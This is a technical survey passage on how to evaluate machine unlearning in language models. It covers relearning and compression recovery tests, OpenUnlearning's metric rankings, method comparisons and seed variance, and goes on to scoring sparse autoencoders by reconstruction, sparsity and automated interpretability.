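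NPO's recovery after training on unrelated tasks is strong evidence that the model had kept much of what it needed to answer the questions. RMU's recovery is harder to interpret. Without a retrained model for WMDP, nobody can tell how much of the rise to 0.79 came from knowledge left in the weights and how much came from new learning on the forget texts. Fan and colleagues found a similar split between the two method families on a smaller Llama model, and concluded that testers should report results from both kinds of training.

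A long run of deletions gives the knowledge more chances to return. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu and colleagues tested recovery on Llama-3-8B with models that had gone through a sequence of unlearning requests. They trained the models further on retain texts, on unrelated texts or on a mixture, and separately compressed them to 4 bits. They left out the forget set because they considered it unrealistic to assume that someone trying to recover the data would already have it. Their forgetting score is:

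forget degree = max(0, 1 − |F / F_r − 1|)

F is the geometric mean of probability, ROUGE-L and token accuracy on the forget set, and F_r is the same quantity for the retrained model. The paper's own method, FIT, had the highest forget degree after training on the mixture and after compression. It was competitive, but not always best, after training on retain texts or unrelated texts alone. Three other methods kept moderate scores, and gradient ascent stayed near zero throughout.

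The model had already collapsed under gradient ascent, so its steady score is not a sign of resistance. The formula also makes recovery hard to detect from the score alone. If F_r is 0.4, a model with F of 0.2 has a forget degree of 0.5. If knowledge then comes back and F rises to 0.4, the forget degree rises to 1, as though forgetting had improved. Reporting F before and after each test would show which way the model moved.

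Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off like the one in compression. Large changes to the weights can make the model collapse, while small ones leave the removed knowledge easy to recover. FIT is designed to balance these risks by updating only the quarter of layers most relevant to each request.

Relearning can happen without changing the weights. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests that put related material, such as a summary of a removed book, into the prompt. Even a model never trained on the book could repeat what is in the summary, so the model retrained without the book needs to be given the same summary for comparison. The survey also reports that some unlearned models avoid the subject even when the prompt supplies the context. A retrained model would normally use that context, so avoiding the subject is a sign of forgetting too much.

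*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) objects more broadly that both fine-tuning tests and prompt-based tests can put new information into the model, which is then mistaken for recovered knowledge. It proposes that evaluations add as little information as possible and reflect how people will use the model. Compression and training on unrelated data add little information, but training on the forget set adds more, and without a retrained model for comparison its results are weak evidence about what was left in the weights.

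### How much testing is enough

No finite set of tests can prove that knowledge is absent, because passing them rules out only the recovery routes that the tester tried. A single well-controlled recovery, however, shows that some of the knowledge remains. Lizzo and Heck accept that testing "cannot certify deletion". They argue that a fixed benchmark supports only a claim about that benchmark, even when wider testing would take too many resources. They recommend that benchmarks specify which access paths a claim of forgetting has been tested against.

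How strong a test a developer needs depends on the aim. If the aim is only to stop a hosted model from showing certain content, tests with reworded and translated prompts matter most, because users can change their questions but can't retrain the model. A compression test also matters if the developer serves a compressed version. A claim to have deleted someone's data is about the model itself, so the model should still match a retrained one after rewording, compression and relearning.

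A developer who publishes the weights of a model after removing dangerous knowledge has a harder problem, because anyone can then train the model further. If the model relearned the material at the same speed as a model retrained without it, that would show that unlearning left no detectable head start, but it would offer little protection if both could learn the material quickly and with little effort. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* distinguishes whether the information is still in the weights from whether someone can easily make the model useful for the task again. For this developer, the total effort needed for relearning matters as well as the comparison with a retrained model.

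## Checking unlearning scores and comparing methods on equal terms

Different forgetting scores can give conflicting results for the same model, so researchers need to know which ones to trust. They can only check a score on models where they already know whether the facts are present. Dorna and colleagues therefore trained 60 such models, half with the facts to be forgotten and half without, and tested how well 12 metrics distinguished the two groups.

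The test is part of OpenUnlearning, a code library released in March 2025 that brings TOFU, MUSE and WMDP together. Before then, many methods worked only with the benchmark their designers had used. RMU was available only for WMDP, for example, and NPO had different versions for TOFU and MUSE, so two published results could differ because of the code rather than the methods. The preprint lists nine unlearning algorithms, while the abstract that Dorna and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 lists 13, with the same 16 evaluations. According to the preprint, the TOFU and MUSE repositories now point users to OpenUnlearning as the maintained version.

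### Models that did and did not learn the facts

The facts come from TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 authors. All 60 models started as Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and trained on the other 180 authors. They differ in what else they trained on:

| 30 models with the facts | 30 models without the facts |
|---|---|
| The original questions and answers | Nothing further |
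| The same questions with reworded answers | The same questions with wrong answers |
| Biographies of the 20 authors | Biographies of random celebrities |

The team trained on each of these six datasets at five learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights. They saved each model after 5 and 10 passes through the data, which gave 60 models in total.

The variants make it harder for a metric to do well for the wrong reason. A model trained on wrong answers has learned the authors' names and the style of the answers, so its ROUGE score may be high even though it was never trained on the facts. A model trained on biographies has been trained on the facts but not on the wording that TOFU tests for.

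Faithfulness is the AUC for separating models with the facts from models without them. ROUGE had a faithfulness of 0.79, so it gave the higher score to the model without the facts in about a fifth of the 900 pairs of one model from each group. For each metric, the team also found the cut-off that best separated the groups, for use in the next test.

### Whether a good score lasts

A metric can separate these 60 models and still be too lenient with unlearned models. To test for this, Dorna and colleagues made about 400 unlearned models using eight methods at various settings. For each metric, they kept the models that scored below its cut-off, and so counted as having forgotten the facts, and that had lost no more than 20% of their utility. They then put these models through relearning or quantization. If the knowledge came back too easily, the metric had wrongly counted those models as having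 forgotten it.

In the relearning test, the unlearned model and a retrained model both train on the forget set for one pass. If m is the metric, scaled so that 1 means the most knowledge, robustness to relearning is:

R = min(1, rise in m for the retrained model / rise in m for the unlearned model)

For quantization, the team compressed the unlearned models to 4 bits and compared each model with itself:

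Q = min(1, m before compression / m after compression)

If relearning raises m by 0.3 on the retrained model and by 0.6 on the unlearned one, R is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If compression raises m from 0.2 to 0.25, Q is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. Taken literally, the paper's notation puts the value after compression in the numerator, but that would give a perfect score to a metric that doubled, which contradicts the paper's description of the test.

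Robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The overall score needs both because a metric that always returned the same number would be perfectly robust but uninformative. For extraction strength, R is 0.68 and Q is 0.95, so robustness is 0.79. Its faithfulness is 0.92, so its overall score is 0.85.

| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Quantization (Q) | Relearning (R) |
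|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability, paraphrased answer | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference, zlib | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
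| ROUGE with a "Sure, here is the answer:" prompt | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

Extraction strength ranks first, and an earlier comparison of four metrics also favoured it. Truth ratio has the highest faithfulness, meaning that it best separates models trained on the facts from models that weren't. But many of the unlearned models that passed by truth ratio regained the facts much faster than a retrained model did, so a good truth ratio after unlearning is weaker evidence that the facts are gone than its faithfulness suggests. Three of the four membership inference attacks also separate the two groups well, but their Q is about 0.5, which corresponds to a score that doubles when the model is compressed. This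 is a problem for benchmarks such as MUSE that base their privacy score on membership inference.

Some of these differences may come from the formulas. Q is a ratio, so the same absolute rise lowers it more when a metric is close to zero. If compression raises probability from 0.01 to 0.02, Q is 0.5, but if it raises ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.41, Q is 0.98. Even a retrained model has a ROUGE of about 0.4 on TOFU, which may partly explain why the ROUGE metrics have a Q of at least 0.85 and the two probability metrics only 0.60. The R and Q values for different metrics also come from different sets of models, because each metric has its own cut-off for including models in the test.

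Small gaps in faithfulness also mean little. With 30 models on each side, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual approximation. Seven metrics have a faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.95, so their order could easily change with another set of models.

The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since it comes from one model with a billion parameters and one TOFU task. Dorna and colleagues call for tests on more setups and add that a good metric may need more than faithfulness and robustness. They also tried a third kind of robustness test, probing, in which they read answers from one of the model's middle layers. They left it out of the ranking because 11 of the 12 metrics scored 0.99 or 1.

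### The best metric for another kind of model

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MMUnlearning*, ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text. They used MLLMU-Bench, a privacy benchmark that pairs pictures with questions about people. BLEU was the best of their 13 metrics, scoring 0.95 overall, and ROUGE was second. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference answer.

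| Metric | Overall, text model | Overall, image-and-text model | Relearning, text model | Relearning, image-and-text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | Not tested | 0.68 | Not tested |
| BLEU | Not tested | 0.95 | Not tested | 0.99 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| LOSS | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
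| zlib | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Min-K% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Nobody has compared BLEU with extraction strength directly, because each test left out the metric that ranked first in the other. The rank correlation between the two tests' overall orderings of the seven metrics they share is about 0.64. Of these seven, Min-K%++ ranks last in both tests, while ROUGE ranks fourth in one and first in the other.

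The overall scores are higher for the image-and-text model partly because Chen and colleagues compute Q as a ratio of forgetting scores (where 1 means fully forgotten), while OpenUnlearning uses a ratio of knowledge scores. If compression raises a model's knowledge score from 0.1 to 0.2, its forgetting score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so Q is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 by the OpenUnlearning formula but 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 by Chen and colleagues' formula.

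This can't explain why truth ratio's relearning score changed from 0.43 to 0.99, since both papers use essentially the same relearning formula. One possible reason is that LLaVA had little to relearn. Before any unlearning, it correctly answered 13.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions about the people to forget, compared with 12.5% for a retrained model. With such a small gap, an unlearned model could hardly recover much faster than a retrained one.

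A team that wants to rely on a metric should therefore repeat the test on its own kind of model and data. For a small model, this takes a few dozen fine-tuning runs.

### Eight methods on one task

Dorna and colleagues also used the library to compare eight unlearning methods on the same TOFU task and model. All but RMU combine the following with ordinary training on the retain set:

- GradDiff (gradient difference) uses gradient ascent on the forget questions.
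- IdkNLL trains the model to answer the forget questions with "I don't know".
- IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.
- NPO makes the original answer less probable than it was under the target model, with a push that weakens as the probability falls.
- SimNPO works like NPO but replaces the comparison with the target model by a fixed margin and corrects for the length of the answer.
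- AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible false answers, which the model itself has made up, to the original answer.
- UNDIAL lowers the score of each original token in the target model's predictions and trains the model to match the altered predictions.
- RMU pushes the model's activations on forget texts towards a random vector and holds its activations on retain texts close to their original values.

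The ranking uses three composite scores. The memorisation score combines the four best metrics for knowledge (extraction strength, exact memorization, truth ratio and the probability of the paraphrased answer), each subtracted from 1 so that higher means less knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those for the retrained model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a classifier's judgement of whether the answers to forget questions are gibberish, both relative to the target model. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

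| Model | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
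| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Target model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SimNPO's overall score, for example, is 3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 3/5.71 = 0.53. RMU scores only 0.01 lower, but it removed more of the knowledge and lost more than a third of the target model's utility, whereas SimNPO lost none.

Removing the privacy score, one of three in the ranking, moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. The rank correlation between the two orders is about −0.6, so the new order is closer to the reverse of the old one than to the original. The ranking should include the privacy score when the aim is to meet deletion requests, but the score matters less when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge.

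Both rankings are flawed because the formula counts what the retrained model can guess about the 20 authors as remaining knowledge. This gives the model a memorisation score of 0.31 and an overall score of only 0.58. A method with scores of 0.50, 0.70 and 1.00 would get 0.68 overall and outrank it, despite being less like a model that never saw the data. Without the privacy score, six of the eight methods outrank the retrained model. (The paper prints 0.58 for the retrained model in that ranking too, but its memorisation and utility scores give 0.47.) For deletion requests, it would make more sense to score methods by how close their memorisation score is to 0.31, and SimNPO is the closest of the eight.

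How each method is tuned also affects the ranking. Dorna and colleagues report 27 tuning trials per method, though the settings in their appendix give 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. For each method, they picked the model with the best harmonic mean of memorisation and utility. They left privacy out of the selection because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have.

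This rule is realistic, but it tends to favour settings that forget too much. A gentler version of GradDiff might have had a much better privacy score, but under this rule it would have lost to a version that forgot more. GradDiff's last place therefore reflects both the method and this way of tuning it. The paper acknowledges that how models are selected can significantly change the ranking.

### How much depends on the starting model

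The comparison gives one overall score per method but doesn't show how much that score would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies this variation. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Researchers often train one target model and then run the unlearning method on it several times with different seeds. This shows how much the unlearning varies on that model, but not how the method would do on another target model trained the same way.

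Suppose a team trains I target models and runs the method J times on each. Let V_train be the variance of the score between target models, and V_unlearn the variance between unlearning runs on the same target model. The variance of the average score is then:

variance of the average = (V_train + V_unlearn / J) / I

With a single target model, I is 1, and the variance can't fall below V_train however many times the team repeats the unlearning.

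Lanyon and colleagues estimated both variances for image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and 10 unlearning seeds for each. For UNSIR, a method for removing a whole class of images, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 between target models and 22.9 between unlearning runs, in squared percentage points. If a team runs UNSIR ten times on one target model, the standard deviation of the average accuracy is √(38.6 + 2.29), or 6.4 percentage points. If it runs UNSIR once on each of ten target models, the standard deviation is √((38.6 + 22.9)/10), or 2.5 points. Both plans use ten unlearning runs, but the second requires nine more target models.

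The problem is worst for deterministic methods, which always give the same result from the same target model. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set, is deterministic in the paper's corrected version. Ten runs on one target model would show no variation, but the variance between target models averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. The team had not retuned SSD after correcting it, so a tuned version may vary less. For a method that retrains the model with random labels, however, results varied more between unlearning runs than between target models when the aim was to remove part of a class.

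The paper includes a small test on language models, run with the OpenUnlearning code on TOFU's 40-question forget set. The team trained five new copies of the Llama-3.2-1B target model and ran each method once on each copy. Across the five copies, the scores for gradient ascent and at least one other method spanned nearly the full possible range on both forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is unstable with so few questions, but this doesn't explain the spread in model utility, which TOFU measures on other questions. Five copies are too few to estimate the variance well, but they are enough to cast doubt on a ranking in which 0.01 separates the top two methods.

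A new target model took about ten minutes to train, so researchers working at this scale can afford several. For a fixed amount of computation, the best number of unlearning runs per target model is roughly:

J = √((V_unlearn / V_train) × (cost of training / cost of unlearning))

rounded up to a whole number. If the two variances are equal and training takes nine times as long as unlearning, the team should run the method three times on each target model and spend the rest of its budget on more target models. High precision can still be out of reach. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that it would take 184 training seeds on average to estimate UNSIR's accuracy on the forgotten class to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence. Most teams will have to use fewer seeds and publish the spread.

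### Controls for a fair comparison

Results should include scores for both the untouched target model and the retrained model. Chen and colleagues included both when they compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, scoring each by the ordinary average of forgetting, utility and robustness. The two best methods scored 0.647, only 0.025 above the target model's 0.622 without any unlearning. The retrained model scored 0.638, and three of the ten methods scored below the untouched model. When a benchmark has no retrained model, as with WMDP, the untouched model's score still shows how much of a method's score can be reached without unlearning.

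The comparison should also include simple gradient methods, properly tuned. Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, tied for first in that comparison with MIP-Editor, a newer method that edits only the chains of neurons it identifies as carrying the unwanted knowledge. MIP-Editor kept more utility, while gradient difference forgot more. Plain gradient ascent shows how a composite score can mislead. It came first for robustness, at 0.881, and second for forgetting, but its utility was only 0.066 because it had wrecked the model. Its ordinary average was still 0.574, whereas its harmonic mean would have been about 0.17.

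Another control is a prompt-only baseline, in which the unchanged target model is instructed not to reveal anything about the forget set. Neither comparison includes one. Dorna and colleagues exclude prompting methods because instructions pile up as deletion requests accumulate, which is a good reason not to rely on them in a product. But a prompt is useful as a control because it leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot have removed anything from the model. If the prompted model does as well on some score as an unlearned one, that score can't distinguish removal from suppression. If the aim is only to keep the model from showing the material to users, a prompt that works equally well also has the advantage of requiring no training.

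A fair comparison also requires equal effort to find good settings for each method. Chen and colleagues tried between 3 and 27 settings per method. The four methods with 27 settings averaged 0.637 overall, the four with nine averaged 0.611 and the two with three averaged 0.601. The methods with more settings may be better, but the extra tuning could also explain their higher scores. Using the same number of trials for each method is a reasonable minimum, though equal computation may be fairer when running times differ greatly.

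A team should fix the rule for choosing among those trials in advance and publish it with the results. The rule should state which scores count, how they are combined and which questions they use. Chen and colleagues chose each method's best model on the same questions they reported, and they warn that the results may therefore be optimistic. Dorna and colleagues defend tuning on the forget set, arguing that the developer knows exactly what must be removed and may check it as often as necessary. This argument is convincing for the forget questions, but it doesn't extend to utility, because users will ask about far more than any retain set contains. A team should therefore choose settings on one set of utility questions and report results on another.

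Finally, a comparison should cover several target models, with each method run on all of them. Researchers can then calculate the differences between methods on each model separately, so that no method gains or loses because it started from an easier or harder model. If SimNPO beats RMU by 0.01 on average but loses on two of five target models, the test hasn't shown which method is better.

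## Scoring a sparse autoencoder without labelled concepts

Researchers often score SAEs with measures that need only ordinary text, not labelled concepts. Some measures compare the SAE's reconstruction with the original activation. Others test how well a short written description of a latent predicts when that latent fires.

### Sparsity and reconstruction

The tester runs the language model on N tokens, passes each activation vector x through the SAE, and calculates:

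L0 = (1/N) · Σ (number of non-zero entries in z)

MSE = (1/N) · Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

explained variance = 1 − Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

Each sum runs over the tokens, and x̄ is the average activation vector. The mean squared error (MSE) depends on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, the same relative error gives an MSE a hundred times as large. Explained variance corrects for this. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs x̄.

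*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) also uses cosine similarity, which misses shrinkage because it compares only the directions of x and x̂. If x is (3, 0) and x̂ is (2.5, 0), the cosine similarity is 1, the highest possible score.

These scores don't show how much the error matters to the language model, which may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. To test this, the tester puts x̂ in place of x and lets the model continue its computation. The cross-entropy loss measures how well the model then predicts the next token (lower is better). Karvonen and colleagues define loss recovered as:

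loss recovered = (H_SAE − H_zero) / (H_orig − H_zero)

H_orig is the model's normal loss, H_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H_zero is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.4, 2.6 and 12.4, loss recovered is (2.6 − 12.4) / (2.4 − 12.4) = 0.98. This is close to the perfect score of 1, even though the reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2, which means the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (using the geometric mean).

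The score looks so good because zeroing the activation raises the loss so much. At a layer where zeroing raised the loss only to 4.4, the same rise of 0.2 would give a loss recovered of 0.90. Papers should therefore report the three losses as well as the ratio. Even then, better predictions on some tokens can cancel out worse ones on others, leaving the loss unchanged. KL divergence avoids this cancellation by comparing the model's full next-token probabilities before and after the replacement.

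### Latents that never fire or fire too often

A latent's density is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. L0 is the sum of all the densities, so it doesn't show how they vary between latents. An SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 80 has an average density of 0.5%, but 40 of its latents might fire on every token and 8,000 might never fire.

Gupte and colleagues note that both extremes make an SAE less interpretable. A latent that fires on nearly every token can't pick out a specific concept, and a dead latent, which never fires, describes nothing. Dead latents also make a dictionary smaller than it seems. The SAE in this example effectively has 8,000 latents, so comparing it with one that uses all 16,000 would be misleading.

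### Why SAEs need a curve

An SAE can usually reconstruct activations better by using more latents. Karvonen and colleagues show the extreme case with principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each activation as a sum of perpendicular directions. PCA reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the activation's number of dimensions, which is 2,304 for the Gemma-2-2B model in Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*.

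Suppose one SAE has an explained variance of 0.80 at an L0 of 50, and another has 0.85 at an L0 of 150. The second may reconstruct better only because it activates three times as many latents. Researchers therefore train each design at several sparsity levels and plot its reconstruction score against L0. On this sparsity-fidelity curve, the better design has the higher score at the same L0.

Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They recommend testing new designs across the range from 20 to 200, with comparable baselines. In their results, the designs differed clearly below 100, but most scored about the same between 100 and 500. Many other SAE scores also vary with L0, so they should be compared across the same range. The dictionaries should also be the same size, because larger ones generally have a higher loss recovered.

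An SAE design with a better curve of reconstruction against sparsity isn't necessarily more interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 and still reveal nothing useful about the model.

Sarawatula and Klindt found a less extreme case in practice. They trained SAEs on whitened activations, which are rescaled to vary equally in every direction. Their TopK SAEs provide the cleanest comparison because k fixes the number of active latents with or without whitening. On average, whitening lowered explained variance from 0.84 to 0.79 and loss recovered from 0.99 to 0.97. But the accuracy of probes that used a single latent to detect a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, rose from 0.75 to 0.81. This may be because ordinary training concentrates on the directions in which activations vary most,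 while some concepts lie in other directions.

Reconstruction error (MSE) is a precise metric. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that none of the other metrics he tested separated SAEs as clearly and steadily. MSE is therefore useful for detecting a change in reconstruction, but its precision doesn't show that an SAE with lower MSE has better latents.

### Automated interpretability, step by step

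Automated interpretability, or autointerp, uses language models to describe latents and check the descriptions. OpenAI researchers introduced the idea in 2023 for individual neurons. In SAEBench, GPT-4o mini does both jobs for 1,000 latents, which the tester samples from those that are not dead:

1. The tester runs two million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, in sequences of 128 tokens, and records where each latent fires.
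2. For each latent, the tester picks the sequences with the highest activations and samples others with probability proportional to their activation. GPT-4o mini sees these sequences with the active tokens marked and writes a short description of what the latent responds to.
3. The tester puts together 14 held-out sequences without marks. Two have the highest activations, two come from sampling in proportion to activation, and ten are random. The tester then shuffles them.
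4. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, reads the description and predicts which of the 14 sequences activate the latent.

The score for a latent is the share of correct predictions:

accuracy = (number of correct predictions) / 14

The SAE's score is the average over its latents. Because the sample excludes dead latents, an SAE can score well even if most of its latents never fire.

The test set also makes a high score easier to get than it seems. If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of 14 right, a score of 0.71. Chanin reports an average of 0.839 for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, or about 11.7 correct answers out of 14. This is well above the 0.5 expected from coin flips, but it is fewer than two more correct answers than the judge would get by always saying "no".

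Accuracy can also give different kinds of mistakes the same score. Suppose the judge finds only two of the four activating sequences and rejects all ten others when given one description, but finds all four and accepts two of the others when given another. Both descriptions score 12/14, or 0.86. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating sequences and the accuracy on non-activating ones, is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. A judge that rejects every sequence would get a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

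Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that autointerp often struggles to separate SAE architectures, and the composition of the test set probably contributes. If judges find 60% of the activating sequences for one SAE and 70% for another, and make no other mistakes, the scores are 0.886 and 0.914, so a difference of ten percentage points in what the descriptions capture changes the score by less than three.

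### What a good description can miss

A vague description can score well because the judge usually only has to distinguish activating sequences from random text. Suppose one latent fires on contracts, another fires on court rulings, and GPT-4o mini describes both as "legal text". That description would score well for both latents against random web pages, although it doesn't capture what is specific to either. Adding other kinds of legal text to the test set would reveal the problem.

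*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) argues that if two latents have the same description and fire on the same test texts, any score based only on the description and on which texts activate the latent must be the same for both. Such a score can't show that a description identifies one latent rather than a group of them. Testing whether the description predicts the effect of changing the latent's activation comes closer, but several related latents may have the same effect.

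Autointerp also measures only what makes a latent fire, and a latent with a clear description may have little influence on what the model writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared autointerp scores with steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes to push the text towards a concept. A language model judge graded the text for the concept, instruction following and fluency.

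Across 90 SAEs on three language models, the rank correlation between autointerp and steering scores was about 0.30 (Kendall's tau). Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher autointerp score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 of about 50, but there was no clear relationship at an L0 of 320 or above. The correlation fell to about zero when the team selected the latents that most changed the model's next-token probabilities. A high autointerp score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE will be useful for steering, though an SAE that steers poorly can still be useful for understanding a model.

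### Other ways to use a judge

SAEBench's test is a form of detection, one of several ways to score a latent with a language model:

| Test | What the judge does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token from the description | Correlation with the real activations |
| Detection | Predicts which unmarked texts activate the latent | Accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens in a text fit the description | Balanced accuracy or AUC |
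| Purity | Rates how well texts fit the description | Whether the texts with higher activations fit better |
| Intruder detection | Picks the one text in a group that doesn't activate the latent | Accuracy |

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested the first four tests on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, varying the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. For every test and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the SAE architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the architecture for less than 7%. The architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

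Some of the variation between corpora may be real, since a latent that responds to code will behave differently on Wikipedia. This explanation is less convincing for two general collections of web text, but scores disagreed between those too. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed.

The results are most worrying for researchers who use these scores to pick individual latents. On three of the four tests, the ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Averages over many latents are steadier. On Pythia, the average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. Comparing architectures still requires scoring them by the same procedure, and the result can depend on the test. The largest difference on Pythia, between Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs, was 0.44 standard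 deviations on simulation but only 0.01 on fuzzing.

How the examples are constructed can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing results for 500 latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs. In 91% of the activating examples, the highest activation was on the middle token of a 17-token window. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 without using the description. The language model judges, which read the description, scored 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code, but a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

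The judges may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also ran simulation with a commercial model called Jev on a separate set of latents (49 of the first 50 in the same SAE). The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's examples and 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random points, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73. The examples also differed in length and composition, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust the level of such scores, but it doesn't show that the rankings are wrong.

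Chen recommends publishing the judge's score alongside the best score that a rule can reach without the description. He also tested the judge with shuffled descriptions, which lowered Jev's score on ordinary text to 0.013. SAEBench has no marks that a rule could use, but a rule that always answers "no" also works without the description, so its score of about 0.71 would be a useful reference.

Intruder detection tests whether the examples that activate a latent have something recognisable in common. It uses no description, so a vague one can't raise the score. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to a model of protein structure. Each set has four windows that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and the task is to find the intruder. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20, and the paper counts a latent as interpretable at 0.5 or above.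 However, the result also depends on how similar the intruder is to the other four windows.

### Scoring without a language model judge

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) works directly with the latents' activations instead of using the judge. It has 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, all written by GPT-4.1. One story in each pair shows the subject in an extreme form, and the other shows its opposite. For "computer", one story is about an immensely powerful machine and the other is about a device that can't add two numbers.

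The tester averages each latent's activation over all the tokens in a story. If V₁ and V₂ are the resulting lists of averages for the two stories, the scores are:

contrast = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence = max |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂) over all pairs|

CE-Bench score = contrast + independence − 0.25 · S

The maximum is over all latents, and S is a sparsity term. The paper also rescales the differences, but this example omits that step. Suppose one latent averages 2.0 in the story about the powerful computer and 0.5 in the other, a contrast of 1.5. Another latent responds to computers in general and averages 1.0 in both stories, so its contrast is zero. Its sum over the two stories is 2.0, so if its usual sum over a pair of stories is 0.2, its independence is 1.8. If these are the largest values of contrast and independence, the total before the sparsity term is 3.3.

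The method gives the same result every time and doesn't require paying for a judge. But because it takes the maximum, one or two latents can determine the score for a story pair, regardless of the thousands of others. A high score also shows only that some latent responds differently to the stories, and a person might still be unable to say what that latent represents.

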